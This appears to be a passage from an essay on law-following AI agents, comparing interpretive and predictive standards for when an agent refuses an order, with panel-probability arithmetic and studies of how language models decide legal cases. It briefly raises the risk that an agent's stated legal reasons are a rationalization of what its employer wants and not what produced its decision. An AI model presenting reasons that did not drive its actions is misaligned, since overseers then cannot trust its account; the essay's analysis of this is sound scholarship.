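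In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) sees a similar structure in how developers train language models. Training data works like precedent because the model extends patterns in the data to new requests. When several outputs would fit those patterns, developers use principles such as fairness to favor one.

Under the interpretive standard, an agent could read every reported case and might apply the test of fit more thoroughly than any human judge. But it can't learn what is fair to a careless driver just by reading more cases. If it relies on principles that its developer trained into it, the developer's values will shape how it applies the test of justification. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted the law to replace those values, but under this standard it can fully do so only where the law is fairly clear.

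Dworkin's method offers some protection against unorthodox conclusions. Suppose an agent that processes tax payments reads the Constitution and agrees with Chief Justice Chase that Congress cannot make people accept paper money. If it considered only the text, it might reject payments in dollars. The test of fit would stop it, because the Supreme Court rejected Chase's view in 1871 and the country has relied on paper money ever since. The danger is greater on new questions with few precedents. Thousands of copies of one agent could act on an eccentric theory at once, whereas a lawyer who held that theory would affect only her own clients.

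It is also hard to check whether an agent is interpreting the law in good faith. O'Keefe and colleagues want a way to distinguish a sincere attempt to follow the law from a rationalization of whatever the employer wants. Llewellyn's paired canons suggest that an agent could write a respectable opinion for either side of many disputes. Workshop participants discussed systems that diagram a legal argument, with a source for each step. A diagram would help a lawyer find bad arguments but would not show that the agent acted because of the argument.

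### Two new judges

The standards can give different answers in the same case. Suppose a federal agency tells its agent to buy phone location records and search them without a warrant, and the statutes and precedents do not settle whether this is lawful. A challenge would go to an appeals court with 12 judges, who hear cases in random panels of three. The agent correctly forecasts that seven of the judges would find the search lawful and five would not.

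There are 220 ways to choose three judges from 12. In 35 of them, all three judges come from the seven, and in 105 exactly two do, so the agency would win before 140 of the 220 panels, or 64%. An agent that goes by the likelier outcome runs the search. Two of the seven judges then retire, and their replacements think such searches are illegal. With only five judges on its side, the agency would win before 80 panels, or 36%. The agent now refuses to run the search, even though the statutes, the Constitution and the precedents have not changed.

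| Judges out of 12 who would find the act lawful | Chance that a random panel of three finds it lawful |
|---|---|
| 5 | 36% |
| 7 | 64% |
| 9 | 87% |
| 10 | 95% |

The developer could make the agent more cautious by requiring a 90% chance that the act is lawful. The agent would refuse both before and after the retirements, because it would need 10 of the 12 judges to consider the act lawful. This works for searches, which an agency can usually postpone. It works less well for an agent that handles disability claims, because wrongly refusing to pay is also illegal.

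The result also depends on which court the agent forecasts. If the full court always reheard such cases, the agency would be certain to win 7–5 before the retirements and certain to lose 7–5 after them, so the two appointments would have an even larger effect.

A defender of the predictive standard can reply that the new judges have the same authority as the old ones, and that any competent lawyer would change her advice after the retirements. That is a good defense of using forecasts as advice. But when a lawyer tells the agency that it will probably lose, the agency still decides whether to take the risk, whereas the AI agent's forecast determines whether the search happens.

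An interpretive agent would give the same answer before and after the retirements. If the court ruled on such searches, both kinds of agent would have to account for the ruling, because precedent is one of the legal sources. The standards therefore differ mainly in the period between a change of judges and a ruling. That period could last for years, and under the predictive standard it might never end. If every agent refuses to run the search because it expects the agency to lose, nobody has a search to challenge, so the court can't rule on one and show that the forecast was wrong.

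### How language models decide cases

Either standard requires a model that can apply it. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the war-crimes appeal that Spamann and Klöhn had used to test federal judges. The precedent strongly affected the model's decisions but sympathy for the defendant did not, which was the opposite of the pattern among the judges. Law students in the same experiment had decided much as the model did. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model behave more like a judge, but none worked. It stayed formalist even when they asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, according to their summary, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*.

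Posner and Saran later gave GPT-5 the car-accident case in which judges had to choose between two states' laws. It reached the legally correct result 100% of the time, compared with 52% for the judges. They caution that a departure from the law is not always a mistake. Half of the judges were applying a loose standard, and some may have used the discretion it gave them to reach a result they thought fairer.

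These results support the interpretive standard where the rules are fairly clear, since the model applied them more reliably than the judges did. They also show that a good reading of the law can be a poor forecast of what real courts decide. An agent that expected the judges in the second experiment to reach the legally correct result would have been right only 52% of the time.

The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner offered an explanation. He said that models learn from the "official story" of law in published opinions, which leaves out much of what influences judges. A developer who wanted accurate forecasts would therefore need to train the model on how judges vote, as Stiglitz did for the Supreme Court. Posner also warned that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. Hutcheson's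 account of his hunches raised the same doubt about human judges.

Posner doubts that AI will replace judges, but some judges already consult it. Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked language models whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, although the answer did not affect the outcome of the case. *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) discusses his opinions and a proposal by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman to use models to interpret contracts. The article is skeptical, arguing that models can produce persuasive legal rhetoric without legal reasoning.

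If judges come to rely heavily on such answers, the predictive standard becomes partly circular, because the agent would be forecasting a judge who asks a similar model what the words mean. If the agent misread a law, that judge might repeat the mistake, whereas a judge who interpreted the law independently could correct it.

### Who gains power

O'Keefe and colleagues worry that one trial judge could change how every law-following agent in the country reads a law. Even an honest judge may have an unusual legal philosophy, and people would have a strong incentive to pressure her. They suggest that three trial judges, chosen at random from around the country, decide such disputes first. Congress already requires three-judge courts for certain election cases.

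Random panels protect very well against eccentric judges. If one judge in 20 holds some odd view, a single random judge will hold it 5% of the time, but a panel of three will have a majority for it only about 0.7% of the time. Panels help much less when judges are closely divided. If 55% of judges favor one side, a single judge will rule for that side 55% of the time and a panel about 57%. The random choice of judges would still decide many disputes, and the result would apply to every agent until a higher court reviewed it.

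The executive could gain even more. Executive Order 14215 already requires federal employees to follow the president's and the attorney general's readings of the law. If the government's AI agents have to do the same, they will refuse an illegal order only when the president agrees that it is illegal. That would defeat much of the proposal's purpose, which is to stop leaders from using obedient machines to break the law.

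But if Congress requires agents to follow either their own reading of the law or a forecast of what courts would decide, it may interfere with the president's constitutional authority over the executive branch. O'Keefe and colleagues leave this question open. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court would probably take the president's objection seriously. The predictive standard has an advantage here. An agent that refuses an order because a court would forbid it is at least deferring to another branch of government, so it has a stronger claim to overrule an elected president than an agent that relies on its own reading of the Constitution.

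Developers also gain power, because they choose the model and how it interprets. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner reports that he and Matthew Krzus asked five AI systems, 158,388 times in total, whether a client should break a contract when a better offer came along and the client could fully compensate the other side, the choice Holmes's coal merchant faced. GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, Gemini Pro 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 3.9%. All the models correctly calculated the price at which breaking the contract became profitable, so arithmetic errors don't explain the difference.

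The wording also affected the models' recommendations. When Rizner and Krzus told the models to act as the client's attorney, Claude Opus 4.1 recommended breaking the contract 24.4 percentage points more often, while Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended it 21 points less often. GPT-5's recommendations didn't change. When the contract included a clause that fixed the damages in advance, the models recommended breaking it an average of 8.9 points more often. Such a clause can reasonably affect the answer, because it may suggest that the parties expected someone to pay instead of performing. The attorney prompt's effect is harder to justify, because the contract and the law were the same and the prompt moved two models in opposite directions.

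Rizner works for a company that sells legal software, and the models are from 2025. The models had to say what the client should do, not what the law required, so the experiment does not show that they disagreed about the law. But a law-following agent has to decide whether a contract obliges it to perform or lets it pay damages instead, and in this experiment the answer depended heavily on which company had built the model.

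A developer that adopts the interpretive standard also has to choose a method of interpretation. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether an agent should be a textualist, who follows the ordinary meaning of the words, or a purposivist, who asks what the law was for. In the Virginia case about turkeys, a textualist agent would probably let the turkeys into the neighbor's field, and a purposivist one might keep them out. American judges disagree about which method is right, and no legislature has settled the question for them. A developer that chose one method for millions of agents would in effect settle it for everyone who used them. Under the predictive standard, the developer doesn't have to choose a method, but it still has to decide which court the agent should forecast and how confident the agent has to be.

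Some of the proposed safeguards would at least make these choices visible. The preprint suggests that developers disclose which laws they instruct their agents to follow and how reliably the agents do so. Developers could also disclose the standard an agent uses when the law is unclear. Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose their models and prompts and check important advice against several systems. When the systems disagree, the agent could refer the question to a human lawyer, as O'Keefe and colleagues think it should in some hard cases. Frequent referrals would be slow, but most orders do not raise hard legal questions.

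O'Keefe and colleagues also propose ways to enforce the basic requirement. Courts could set aside regulations that come from AI henchmen, and government agents could refuse to deal with agents that aren't certified as law-following. These measures would help against agents that ignore the law but would do little about an agent that sincerely follows a disputed reading of it, because whoever certifies agents would first have to decide which reading is right.

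### What developers tell their models about the law

The leading AI developers have published instructions that mention the law. Anthropic's 2023 constitution, a list of principles used to train its model Claude, included an instruction to prefer the response "least associated with planning or engaging in any illegal, fraudulent, or manipulative activity". OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version quoted in *Law-Following AI* included instructions to "comply with applicable laws" and not to take illegal actions. Neither rule specifies whose reading of the law a model should use when lawyers disagree.

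Both companies have since revised these documents. In the constitution it published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to support checks on power even where the law does not require them. This guards against a leader who rewrites or reinterprets the law to remove those checks, but the protection relies on Anthropic's values. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reorganized the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. Obedience to law is not among the five values, though the boundaries could still include a rule against illegal acts. A model might still refuse an illegal order under these documents, but the company would have decided how much weight to give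 the law.
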